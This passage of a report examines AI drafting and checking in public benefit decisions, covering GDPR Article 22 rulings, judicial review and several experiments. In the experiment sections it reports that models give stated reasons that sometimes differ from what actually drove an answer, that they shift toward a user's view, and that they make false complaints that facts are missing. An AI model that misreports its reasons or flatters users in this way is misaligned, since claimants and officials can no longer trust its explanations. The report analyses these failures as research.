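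So two people in the same process can have different rights, depending on how carefully an official read each file. A rejected person can't see how carefully hers was read. An agency that believes its officials review every draft will not tell her about Article 22C, and she would have to prove that the review wasn't meaningful before she could use the rights that might help her prove it.

The draft guidance also suggests that a system which merely applies a rule set by a human may not be making a "decision", and gives the example of a business that accepts only certain payment cards. On a broad reading, a program that refuses a benefit to everyone above an income limit would fall outside Article 22C because its rule is so clear. That reading probably goes too far, since the draft also lists refusing a benefit as a legal effect, and checking income is arguably an analysis of personal information.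 A hybrid system is more clearly covered, because the model evaluates what is in the file.

### A duty to ask whether the tool works

Public law gives claimants another argument, which doesn't depend on whether the decision was solely automated. In the 1970s, the newly elected council in Tameside, near Manchester, abandoned a plan to replace its grammar schools. Teachers were threatening not to cooperate with selecting pupils, and the education secretary thought the council could not finish the selection in time. He ordered it to carry out the plan. The House of Lords held the order unlawful. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The minister had not found out whether the council could manage a reasonable selection without the teachers.

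Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty to inquire extends to an AI system that materially influences a decision. The authority must look into both the facts of the case and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much it must find out depends on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the system.

The standard that courts apply is hard to meet. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), distant relatives of Richard III challenged the plan to rebury him in Leicester, arguing that the government had not consulted them or the wider public (UK Human Rights Blog, *Richard III*, 2014). The court rejected the claim. It is mainly up to the authority to decide what to investigate, and a court steps in only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient, even if further questions would have been sensible.

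Paul Craig, whose textbook Huq cites, doubts that this standard is adequate and suggests more searching review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information about a tool's reliability becomes central to a rational decision once officials rely on the tool heavily. The disagreement matters most when an authority has made some effort to check its tool. An authority that bought a drafting tool and never tested it would be vulnerable to challenge on either view. One that had tested it on old appeals, found errors and corrected them, as Nevada says it did, would probably satisfy the *Plantagenet* test. Craig's approach would also let a judge ask whether nine correct drafts in ten is good enough when an error can deprive someone of her income.

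*Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* notes that claimants have relied on the duty successfully in cases about planning, homelessness, asylum housing and tax. For the claimant whose sister sent 400 euros, the older form of the duty may be more useful than Huq's extension. She could argue that a reasonable official would have asked what the money was for, however accurate the software was in general.

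### What the file would have to show

Most of these arguments need evidence of what the model did in the particular case. Daniel Verloop makes this point about Dutch administrative law in *The Substantiation Gap*. *When AI Makes the Record Unprovable*, from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, is a summary of that paper written by ChatGPT, so some of the emphasis may not be Verloop's. According to the summary, an authority can reach the correct result and still lose in court because it can't show how it formed the record. A court needs to know what the system searched for and displayed, under which settings, and what the official adopted, but it doesn't need an explanation of the model's internal workings.

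In the warehouse worker's appeal, the useful items would be these:

| Item in the file | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Recording and transcript | Whether "can't" became "can" |
| Prompt | What the agency told the model to look for |
| Model version and settings | Which system wrote the draft |
| Retrieved laws and past appeals | Whether the model worked from the wrong law |
| Documents the model received | Whether it missed evidence about her father |
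| First draft and the referee's edits | What the referee changed, if anything |

The agency has to save these records when the decision is made. Rerunning the case later can't recreate them, because the model and the database of laws and past appeals may have changed. Many systems also delete their logs on a schedule set for engineering reasons, which may be before an appeal is over. An official's statement that they reviewed the draft establishes who is responsible, but it can't replace a missing log.

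Verloop's argument is mainly doctrinal, and courts may be more forgiving about gaps in a file. The Dutch parliamentary motion *Motie van het lid Koekkoek c.s* (Koekkoek, 2024) stated that there was no explicit statutory duty to disclose the use of algorithms in decisions or to give reasons for it. The Dutch government discussion paper *Reflectiedocument algoritmische besluitvorming en de Algemene wet bestuursrecht* (internetconsultatie.nl) acknowledges that algorithms can make it unclear which rules or facts a decision rests on.

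If the referee changed nothing, even a complete file can't show whether the referee read the draft carefully and agreed or signed it unread. Figures for many cases would help. Nevada's contract tolerates one wrong draft in ten, so 1,000 drafts at that rate would include 100 wrong ones. If referees changed the result in only 20 of the 1,000, at least 80 wrong decisions would have been signed and issued. The warehouse worker still couldn't tell whether hers was among them, but she would have evidence that referees were missing most of the errors.

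## Experiments that check model output against written rules

Nevada's referees have to find the mistakes in a model's draft by reading it. Software could do part of that job by comparing the reason in a decision letter with the written rules, and researchers have tried this on real benefit decisions. Other experiments measure how well models extract facts, explain refusals and weigh arguments. Nearly all of this is laboratory work, so it shows more about how a design can fail than about how often agencies get decisions wrong.

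### Checking a benefit letter with a solver

CalFresh is California's version of SNAP, the federal food-assistance programme. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a system that checks whether a county's explanation of a CalFresh decision fits the regulations. It has four stages:

1. Software goes through the state's CalFresh regulations and collects the terms they use, such as "gross income" and "household size", merging near-duplicates.
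2. OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, rewrites each provision as a logical rule. The software stores the rule with its legal citation.
3. The same model rewrites the county's explanation in the same vocabulary, and the software adds the facts of the case and the outcome.
4. A solver tests whether the rules, facts, explanation and outcome can all be true together. If they can't, it returns a small group of conflicting statements and the provisions they came from.

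A conflict means that the explanation fails to justify the outcome. The person may still be ineligible for some other reason.

The worked case concerns a man in San Diego who lived alone, worked part-time at Target and also received unemployment benefit. In 2020 the county ended his food benefits because his "gross income exceeds the gross income limit for a household of one". It put his monthly wages at $728.11 and his unemployment benefit at $1,950.30, a total of $2,678.41. The researchers entered a limit of $2,082. The rule is:

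GrossIncome > GrossIncomeLimit(HouseholdSize) → not eligible

The model translated the county's explanation into the same formula. Because $2,678.41 is above the $2,082 income limit and the outcome was "not eligible", the solver found no conflict. When the researchers changed only the outcome, to "eligible", the solver reported a contradiction and cited section 63-409.111, which contains the limit.

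They repeated this with 50 decisions from California's public registry of appeal hearings, ten on each of five topics. They didn't have the original case files, so they reconstructed the county's explanation and the facts from the hearing decisions. They also made a copy of each case with the outcome reversed, for a total of 100 tests.

| Topic | Correct verdicts | Score for naming the right provision |
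|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |

The last column is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the solver leaves out the right provision or adds wrong ones. According to Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, the solver consistently included the right provision, so the low scores must come mostly from wrong additions. If it always included the right provision, a score of 0.51 would mean that only about one in three of the provisions it listed was correct. A benefits lawyer could still use such a list. Duplicate rules may be part of the problem, because the published extract from the rule set has the same income rule under a different provision, section 63-301.1.

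### What the reversed outcomes test

The near-perfect verdicts are much less impressive than they look because the errors were probably easy to detect. Reversing the outcome produces a letter to the effect that "your income is too high, so you qualify", which a county is unlikely to send. A far simpler program that looked for "exceeds the limit" next to "approved" would probably catch most of these. Claimants are more likely to be hurt by an outdated limit, the wrong household size or a missed exemption, and the researchers didn't deliberately introduce any errors of that kind. The paper's abstract claims that the method reveals violations in explanations that look reasonable, but the evaluation used violations the researchers had created.

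The test also treated all 50 original explanations as sound, although the claimant had appealed in every case. The published scores are broken down by topic and not by who won the appeal, so they don't show whether the solver flagged any explanation that a hearing judge had rejected.

The rules themselves also need checking. One regulation requires students to meet an exemption to be eligible. In the published extract, the model's version reads, in effect, "if the applicant is a student, the applicant has an exemption", with no mention of eligibility. Taken literally, this conflicts with the facts of any student who has no exemption, whatever the county decides. The solver would therefore flag even a lawful refusal as inconsistent with the rules. This may be why student status was the only topic with wrong verdicts.

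A person can find that mistake by reading the rule, but the solver can't because it has no other version of the law to compare it with. Using one model for both translations adds to the risk. If o1 drops an exception from the regulation and makes the same assumption when it reads the letter, the two translations will match. A newer model would probably make fewer such errors, but an agency would still need someone who knows the regulations to review the rules.

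### Facts that the solver takes as given

The hearing decision in the San Diego case contains two income limits for a household of one. The county used the ordinary limit of $1,354 in its calculation. The other limit, $2,082, applied to households with a special status called modified categorical eligibility. The man's income was above both, so the choice of limit did not affect the result. But someone with $1,700 a month would fail under the ordinary limit and pass under the higher one, and the solver's result would depend on which limit the researchers had entered.

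He was actually disputing whether his unemployment benefit should count. He testified that someone had told him it wouldn't, and that it might stop that month. Without it his income was $728.11, well under either limit. The regulations count unemployment benefit only so far as the household "reasonably anticipates" receiving it, an open-textured term. The hearing upheld the county, probably rightly, since the payments had been running since April. But the case depended on that judgement, and the solver was given only its result, the number 1,950.30. The claimant whose sister sent her 400 euros would have the same problem with this kind of check.

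Splitting a legal question into smaller ones can nevertheless make a model more accurate. Sadowski and Chudziak (2025), in *Explainable Rule Application via Structured Prompting*, tested this on 95 questions about hearsay, which is roughly a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. In one example, a police officer asks Martin whether he punched James, and Martin smiles and nods. The model first identifies the statement and what it asserts. It then answers narrow questions, such as whether Martin made the statement out of court, and a solver combines the answers. Sadowski and Chudziak put some questions in opposite pairs ("in court?" and "out of court?") so that the model had to choose.

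With this method, o1's F1 score rose to 0.929, from 0.714 when it answered directly after seeing a few examples. The smaller o3-mini rose from 0.74 to 0.867. This is better evidence than the CalFresh test because the questions had known answers and weren't built from obvious contradictions, but it covers only one narrow rule and 95 short questions. Sadowski and Chudziak acknowledge that an extraction error carries through to the result. For example, if the model wrongly classifies a nod as not being a statement, the solver will apply the rule correctly to that error and conclude that the nod isn't hearsay.

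In some systems, the solver can send facts back for correction. The Chinese criminal-law system in *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning*, described earlier, uses a solver to find the smallest set of conflicting statements. It then tells the model that extracted them to revise or drop them, up to three times. This could catch a careless extraction, but it could also remove a true fact because it conflicts with other statements. The record should therefore include the rejected versions, since a claimant would want to know about every fact removed this way.

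Different sentences can pass the same check. In one case, a man had sold two grams of methamphetamine and six other tablets. The system recommended two years in prison and a fine of 10,000 yuan, while the court had imposed one year and two months and a fine of 11,000 yuan. Both sentences satisfy the rule the solver selected, which allows up to three years in prison.

A Danish project takes a more promising approach by showing people the model's interpretation while they can still correct it. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype chat agent for an 11-page government guideline on contact with someone who has Covid-19. The team is also coding part of a 21-page guideline on grants for students with disabilities. A rule engine chooses each question, and a language model converts the free-text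 reply into one of the answers the engine accepts. When the agent asks whether a user lives with the infected person, the user can type "No way, it is my neighbor", and the screen shows the interpretation "No" underneath, with a pencil icon for changing it. If the reply also seems to answer a later question, the agent asks the user to confirm that answer before the engine relies on it.

The engine checks only that an answer has the right form, such as a date or a listed option. Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that it "cannot reject a value that is correctly typed yet incorrectly inferred". They have not reported any accuracy results, but plan to test the agent on invented cases that caseworkers have reviewed. They also report that their rule diagrams become hard to follow beyond 20 to 30 steps, which is a problem if claimants or lawyers are supposed to read them.

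A claimant who sees that the model has labelled a transfer from her sister as "income" can object before the agency refuses her claim. This check works best for simple facts about her own life. She may confirm a legal category she misunderstands, and an agency will sometimes want evidence before it accepts her correction. The check also works only if she takes part in the conversation. A model that reads her bank statements overnight would need a separate step to send her its interpretation.

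### A true reason that leaves the person refused

A refusal letter can cite the right law, describe the facts accurately and still be of little use. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) gives the example of a family applying for public housing who have assets over the $100,000 limit and also own a home they could live in. Either fact is enough for a refusal. A model correctly explains that their assets are too high, but gives only that reason. If they spend some of the money and apply again, they will be refused because of the home.

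The CalFresh checker would probably pass this letter, because excess assets do justify a refusal. Arunkumar V instead tests for recourse validity, which is whether changing the facts that an explanation cites could change the decision. An explanation passes only if it cites at least one fact, other than what the person applied for, from every set of facts that is enough for a refusal. Here the assets and the home are each enough, so a letter that cites only the assets fails.

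The study covered seven sets of rules, including simplified versions of the federal rules on SNAP, public housing and student aid. Because the rules were in code, a program could work out every ground for each refusal exactly. Twenty models wrote 141,750 explanations of 420 invented cases. When a case had several grounds, the results depended heavily on the model:

| Models | Explanations that passed |
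|---|---|
| Open models, 8 to 21 billion parameters | 23–70% |
| Open models, 27 to 32 billion parameters | 44–97% |
| Leading commercial models | 92–99% |

Even the commercial models, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged only 84% when a refusal had four or more grounds. An agency that runs a small model (one with few parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it) on its own computers to protect claimants' data could do much worse.

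A second model can check the explanations, but only if the agency asks it whether acting on them would work. When Arunkumar V asked three models whether the reasons were correct, they rated 84–89% of the explanations highly, and their ratings barely separated useful explanations from useless ones. GPT-6 Luna separated them almost perfectly when asked whether acting on the explanation would work, scoring 0.97 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

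The simplest fix was to add a sentence to the prompt asking for every rule that caused the refusal. This raised the pass rates of 14 open models by 14 to 61 percentage points, though the explanations became longer and often included irrelevant facts. Giving three of the smaller models the full list of grounds from the coded rules worked better still, with an average pass rate of 95%. This is one of the strongest practical arguments for a coded rule layer, which can list every ground for a refusal. An agency could print that list in the letter without using a model to write anything.

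Passing the test doesn't guarantee good advice. When three smaller models had to tell people exactly what to change, following their instructions worked only 17–21% of the time. People also face several grounds at once more often in the invented cases than in real ones, because the study treated every combination of facts as equally likely. But the same problem can arise in appeals as well as new applications, since a claimant who disproves the only ground in her letter can still lose on another that she never had a chance to answer.

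### How far argument sways a model

A model that applies an open-textured term may respond to how well each side argues. Some responsiveness is necessary, because a hearing is pointless if nothing the claimant says can change the result. But too much responsiveness would favour the side with the better lawyer or chatbot.

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested whether the quality of an argument affects how language models decide cases. They used 15 appeals that had divided real judges, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four advocate models each argued both sides of the same cases, producing 1,200 arguments in all. Twenty judge models or settings then decided cases after reading the facts, the legal question and one argument from each party. If argument quality made no difference, each advocate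 model should have won about half the time.

The stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge model. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. It is hard to tell how much of this advantage came from better legal points. Two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on only 100 of 180 pairs, and neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the judge models consistently found it the least persuasive.

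The effect of argument order is harder to defend. Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments without changing the content, and the winner changed in 11–58% of trials, or 11–18% for the large commercial models. Some of that is ordinary variation between runs, since the same models gave their usual answer 89–97% of the time when they saw no arguments. An agency could run each disputed case in both orders and send it to a person whenever the results differ.

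A model can also shift towards the user's view during a conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, in its longer-thinking setting, changed its answer in 11% of trials when given only an argument for the other side, and in 55% when given its own earlier answer followed by a user making the same kind of argument. If an official tells the model they disagree with a draft, the revised draft may agree with the official and so provide little independent check.

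These cases were hard, newer models have since replaced the ones tested, and irrelevant details influence people too. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. They varied whether the precedent supported the conviction and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. Sympathy influenced the judges, while GPT-4o followed the precedent. A model can evidently ignore one kind of irrelevant detail and be influenced by another, so an agency has to test for each separately.

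### Whether the stated reasons match the real ones

A model's stated reasons may be informative even if, as Pesch argues, they always differ from the reasons it produced a decision. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence that stated reasons are informative. They asked 18 models to make yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease or a person earns over $50,000, and to explain each one. Other models then predicted what the original model would decide about a slightly different person, with and without seeing the explanation. An explanation that reflects how the model decides should improve the prediction.

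The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, it has gained 5 of a possible 20 points, for a score of 25%. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, the models' scores ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations raised accuracy more than explanations a different model wrote for the same answer, so they seem to contain some information that another model couldn't guess.

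All five predicting models made a wrong prediction for between about 6% and 15% of explanations, and for mostly 6–8% with the leading models. In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car going straight and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It chose to go straight, on the principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The first explanation looks reasonable until it is compared with the second answer, and a claimant normally sees only her own decision letter. An agency or a court could make the comparison for her by changing one detail of her file and repeating the decision.

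The study found little sign that models were systematically hiding the influence of race or sex. In the income task, changes in education and occupation were more likely to be accompanied by misleading explanations. But *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for factors that affect a model's decisions without appearing in its reasoning, found some in a simulated hiring task. Evidence on the effect of model size is also mixed. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are much better at identifying changes that would alter their own answers, with a correlation of 0.87, but Mayne and colleagues saw no clear trend among commercial models.

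Many refusals are based on something missing from the file. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) tested that kind of reason. Small open models picked one of several short profiles to answer a question and said what a rejected profile lacked, such as a date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. In the main test with four options, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did. The effect wasn't statistically significant with six options, or with three other models.

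About 32% of the specific complaints were also false, because the profile did contain the fact. That rate is high, but the models were small and the task was unrelated to benefits. A claimant who receives a false complaint can point to the page that contains the fact. She is worse off if the document really is missing but its absence didn't affect the answer, because she could supply it and be refused again for a reason nobody has given her.

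### Which errors a rule layer catches

A rule layer deals best with misapplied rules, one of the four ways a decision can go wrong. The hearsay results suggest that moving rule application from the model to a solver also improves accuracy. A solver can check letters written by a model or an official, although the CalFresh experiment has so far shown this only for glaring contradictions.

Writing the rules down also makes a wrong rule easier to find, but someone who knows the regulations still has to check the written rules. Sample cases help only if their expected answers don't come from the same coded rules.

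A rule layer catches misread facts only when they are missing, have the wrong form or contradict something else in the file. A plausible wrong figure passes the checks, so claimants need a chance to see and correct the extracted facts, preferably before the decision.

When a model's stated reasons differ from the real ones, a rule layer helps only with the coded step. The rule trace accurately records the comparison with the limit. But if a model had been used to decide whether to count the San Diego man's unemployment benefit, the explanation for counting it would still come from the model and might not be the real reason.

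## GDPR Article 22: when the model's reading counts as the decision

EU data protection law sometimes lets a claimant demand an explanation of what a model concluded about her. The main rights of this kind apply to solely automated decisions, which Article 22 of the GDPR covers. In the case of the claimant whose sister sent her 400 euros, the model labelled the money "income", but the refusal also depended on an income rule and perhaps an official. Her rights may therefore depend on whether the label itself counts as a decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that a credit score can count as a decision even though a bank makes the final choice, and in 2025 it set out what explanation people can demand. Both cases concerned private credit agencies, so a claimant would have to argue that the rulings also apply to a benefits office.

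### The elements of Article 22

Article 22(1) gives a person the right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects for her or affect her in a similarly significant way. It expressly covers profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as her health or economic situation. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the credit agency involved. According to the Court, Article 22(1) applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has one of those effects.

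Losing a monthly benefit easily meets the condition about effects. The word "decision" is harder to apply, because the GDPR doesn't define it. The Court read it broadly, relying on recital 71 in the regulation's preamble, under which a decision "may include a measure". The recital gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The Court held that Article 22 is a prohibition, although it is worded as a personal right. An agency that makes solely automated decisions without a valid exception breaks the law even if no claimant objects. This helps people who don't know that software handled their case.

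The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In practice, a public body needs a law authorising the decision, because a benefits office, for example, has no contract with its claimants, and someone who needs the money for rent cannot easily refuse consent.

Article 22(3) gives people the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision, but it mentions only decisions based on contract or consent. Where a law authorises the decision, the regulation requires "suitable measures" without listing them. That wording alone could have left benefit claimants with fewer rights than bank customers. In *SCHUFA*, the Court held that the authorising law must provide at least the same three rights and must also oblige the organisation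 to minimise errors and correct inaccurate data. This may be the most useful passage in the judgment for claimants, although the case did not concern benefits.

Under Article 22(4), a solely automated decision can rely on sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or ethnic origin, only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. Both cases also require safeguards. An agency can easily overlook this restriction when a model reads bank statements. It may only want the claimant's income, but the same pages may show payments to a clinic or a church, and the agency would have trouble proving that these didn't influence the label.

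### How a credit score became a decision

A lender turned down OQ, the woman in *SCHUFA*, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner declined to act, so OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice.

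The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Producing that probability is profiling, so the automated-processing condition was also met. For the condition about effects, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is low. Because the score played a "determining role", creating it was itself a decision. The formal ruling applies where a third party "draws strongly" on the score.

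The Court located the decision before a bank's refusal, at a point where no human was involved. It used the banks' behaviour only as evidence of the score's effect and did not examine how much thought bank staff put into a refusal.

The Court was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind the score to OQ, because it had decided nothing. The bank couldn't explain the score either, because it generally doesn't have the information. The Court saw this as a way of circumventing Article 22.

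The ruling meant that credit scoring of this kind was lawful only under one of the exceptions. The only candidate in German law was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. The Wiesbaden court doubted that section 31 was sufficient, because it regulates the use of scores, not their creation. The Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

The same doubt could arise over a hybrid system. A statute might allow an agency to apply an income limit automatically but not mention a model that works out what counts as income. If that labelling is itself a decision, the agency may need a law that covers it too.

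### From scores to labels

Some cases don't need *SCHUFA*. Suppose the model labels the 400 euros as income, code adds the money to the claimant's wages, and the system sends a refusal that no official has seen. The refusal is then a solely automated decision in the ordinary sense. Both steps are automated, so it doesn't help the agency to argue that the model only labelled the money and the fixed rules decided. The decision is still automated even though people wrote the income limit. Recital 71 treats an automatic credit refusal as an automated decision, although a bank's staff presumably chose the threshold for it.

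The case is harder when an official signs the decision. Suppose the official's screen shows wages of 1,300 euros, "other income" of 400 and a limit of 1,500. The official checks the sum and approves the refusal, and the agency argues that a person made the decision.

The claimant's argument can closely follow *SCHUFA*. The model's label determined the result, since she would have qualified if it had chosen "loan". Her case is stronger than OQ's in one respect, because a bank can still lend to someone with a poor score, while an official who accepts the label has to refuse her. The gap in protection also looks similar, because the official can explain the sum and the limit but doesn't know why the model classified the transfer as income.

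The agency could reply that the Court's case involved "three stakeholders": a borrower, a credit agency and a bank. Here a single agency runs the model and employs the official, so it can't send the claimant elsewhere for an explanation, and there is less need to read "decision" broadly. A court could just examine whether the official's involvement was meaningful and, if it wasn't, treat the refusal as solely automated. This reply is good if the agency holds the relevant information. It is weaker if a vendor keeps the prompts and logs, although an agency that hires a vendor to process data on its instructions remains responsible for explaining the result.

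A label also usually has less effect on the outcome than a score. The score is roughly what the bank wants to know, whether the borrower will repay. A label is one input to a calculation, and most labels don't change the result. The claimant earns 1,300 euros, so labelling a transfer as income matters only if the transfer is larger than 200 euros. If her sister had sent 150, the claimant would have qualified under either label. The same model doing the same work would therefore be making a "decision" about one claimant and not about another. If a label can be a decision, it is also unclear whether software makes one when it misreads the birth year on a scanned form and the error makes someone too young for a pension.

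The variation between claimants doesn't seem to rule out applying Article 22, which already depends on the effect on the individual. An agency that can't tell in advance which labels will matter could give every claimant the safeguards.

The date of birth is more troubling. Article 22 covers automated processing *including* profiling, so it isn't limited to evaluations. Recital 71 gives some support for limiting Article 22 to labels that need judgement, including open-textured terms, because it describes decisions that evaluate "personal aspects" of someone. Working out whether a sister's money is income arguably evaluates the claimant's economic situation, while copying a date does not. But the Court has not made this distinction in either credit case.

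On balance, the claimant probably has the better argument when the label settles the outcome and the official has no practical way of questioning it. The position changes with what the official does:

| What the official does | Likely status under Article 22 |
|---|---|
| Never sees the case | The refusal is solely automated, whatever the status of the label |
| Sees only the label, the total and the limit | The label or the refusal probably counts as solely automated |
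| Can open the bank statement but seldom does | Open to dispute; depends on evidence of how officials work |
| Reads the statement, asks about the transfer and chooses the label | Not solely automated |

The disputed situation may well be the most common. In *SCHUFA* the evidence of reliance was that low scores nearly always led to refusals, and an agency's records could produce a similar figure. Suppose officials keep the model's label in 990 of every 1,000 files. That looks like heavy reliance. But if the model is right 99% of the time, careful officials who reread every statement would produce about the same number. The judgment contains no method for telling these apart. An agency could do it by hiding the label from officials in a sample of files and comparing their answers with the model's, or by planting some wrong labels to see who notices. (In the UK, whose replacement for Article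 22 turns on meaningful human involvement, the argument would be mainly about the official.)

### A ten-euro phone contract

If the label or the refusal counts as the decision, Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles the claimant to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The main authority on what that phrase means is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the EU.

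A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet challenged the order, and in October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the GDPR because telling CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" was not enough for her to understand her score.

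The company then gave her no further information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that she had received enough, so she had to go to court again. The information she had received, including a score, showed very good credit standing, but the profile behind the operator's refusal had apparently rated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month.

The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who concluded that CK needed at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

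The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated decision-making works and of the result in their case, because they can't effectively contest a decision they don't understand. The explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, but an organisation can't use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation. The Court suggested that, for a profile like CK's, it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

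### Is the rule layer enough of an explanation?

Suppose the agency answers the claimant's request by sending her the income rule, the exclusion for loans and the rule trace, "1,700 exceeds 1,500". It could argue that this is what the Court wanted, because the reply is short and identifies the criteria, and a technical account of a language model would have been useless to her. The Court also cited official guidance under which organisations need not disclose the full algorithm.

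That reply would probably be adequate if she disputed the limit or the sum, but it doesn't seem adequate when she disputes the label. The Court required an explanation of the principles *actually applied* to get from the personal data to the result, and her data here was a bank statement showing her sister's name and an amount. A rule that loans don't count doesn't cover how the model tells a loan from income. If the model treats every transfer between relatives as income unless the payment reference includes the word "loan", the agency has applied a principle to her that isn't in the rule layer.

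Dun & Bradstreet was in a similar position. It had told CK that it used equal weighting, which didn't fit the result she had received. The Court held that if the "actual" profile differed from what she had been told, the company had to explain the difference.

The agency could add a sentence: "We counted the 400 euros from your sister as income; if it had been a loan, your total would have been 1,300 euros and you would have qualified." Code can generate this without querying the model, and from it she would know exactly what to prove. The ruling probably requires at least this much.

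It still doesn't explain why the model chose "income". The Court's suggestion was about variations in personal data, and the model derived the label from that data. To follow it closely, the agency would have to alter the bank statement, for example by adding the reference "loan until June", and run the model again. If the label changes, the claimant learns that the missing reference mattered. The agency should repeat the run several times, using the version of the model that handled her claim.

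Asking the model for its reason would take less work, but experiments by Mayne and colleagues showed that such reasons can be informative and still sometimes mislead. A plausible sentence about regular family support would not meet the Court's standard if the label depended on something else. An agency that sends such sentences to claimants should at least test them against altered files.

CK's case also suggests that a claimant may be able to avoid the argument about Article 22 by relying on Article 15. Article 15 gives everyone a right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them and check that it is correct, whether or not the decision was solely automated. The Court applied this right to a credit profile that the company had generated itself. An entry reading "transfer from sister: income" is presumably personal data too, so the claimant could ask for it even if an official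 had reviewed her case carefully.

She can also demand the correction of inaccurate data. This works well if the system recorded 400 euros when the statement showed 40. It works less well for "income", which is partly a legal conclusion, and the agency may tell her to appeal instead. (The EU's AI Act has a separate right to an explanation for some high-risk systems, which does not require a solely automated decision.)

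### When the vendor claims a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that further disclosure would reveal a trade secret. An Austrian provision supported this argument by ruling out access, as a general rule, where it would compromise a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR does not permit such a rule. Whoever claims the secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and can order full or partial disclosure. Later in 2025, Spain's Supreme Court also weighed the interests in the particular case when it ordered access to BOSCO's code, though it did so under transparency law.

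A vendor therefore can't end a claimant's request by declaring its prompt secret. But the claimant won't necessarily see the prompt. A judge might read it, decide that the vendor's interest outweighs the claimant's, and give the claimant only a summary, so that she would have to argue about a text she had never read.

A claimant would also need persistence. More than five years passed between CK's 2019 judgment and the Court of Justice's ruling, and CK's case then had to go back to Vienna. Someone living without a benefit can't wait that long, so these rulings will probably help most claimants only if agencies change their standard letters or a regulator makes them.

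### Public bodies since the two rulings

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied *SCHUFA* to a public body within weeks. The country's employment service, AMS, wanted to use software that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work, with counsellors making the final choice about support. A lower court had thought that the counsellors' role took the system outside Article 22. In December 2023 the Supreme Administrative Court set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that the counsellors' formal power to decide was not enough to exclude Article 22, which depended on how far the estimate determined what they did. The estimate was a prediction about a person, much like a credit score, so the case leaves open whether a factual label can also count as a decision.

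Spain's sanction against the ministry behind BOSCO also concerned a public body, but no official looked at BOSCO's refusals, so they counted as automated decisions even without *SCHUFA*.

Much of the other follow-up concerns private companies. Less than two weeks after the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), sent the trade association for financial services firms a circular about the ruling and credit scoring.

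In March 2025 the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), opened a consultation on more general guidance about what meaningful human intervention requires, according to the trade news site PPC Land. Under the draft, the people who assess a case must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. An office whose staff never change a label would therefore have to show that the model had made no mistakes worth correcting. In April 2026 the AP opened another consultation, on draft guidance about the right to an explanation.

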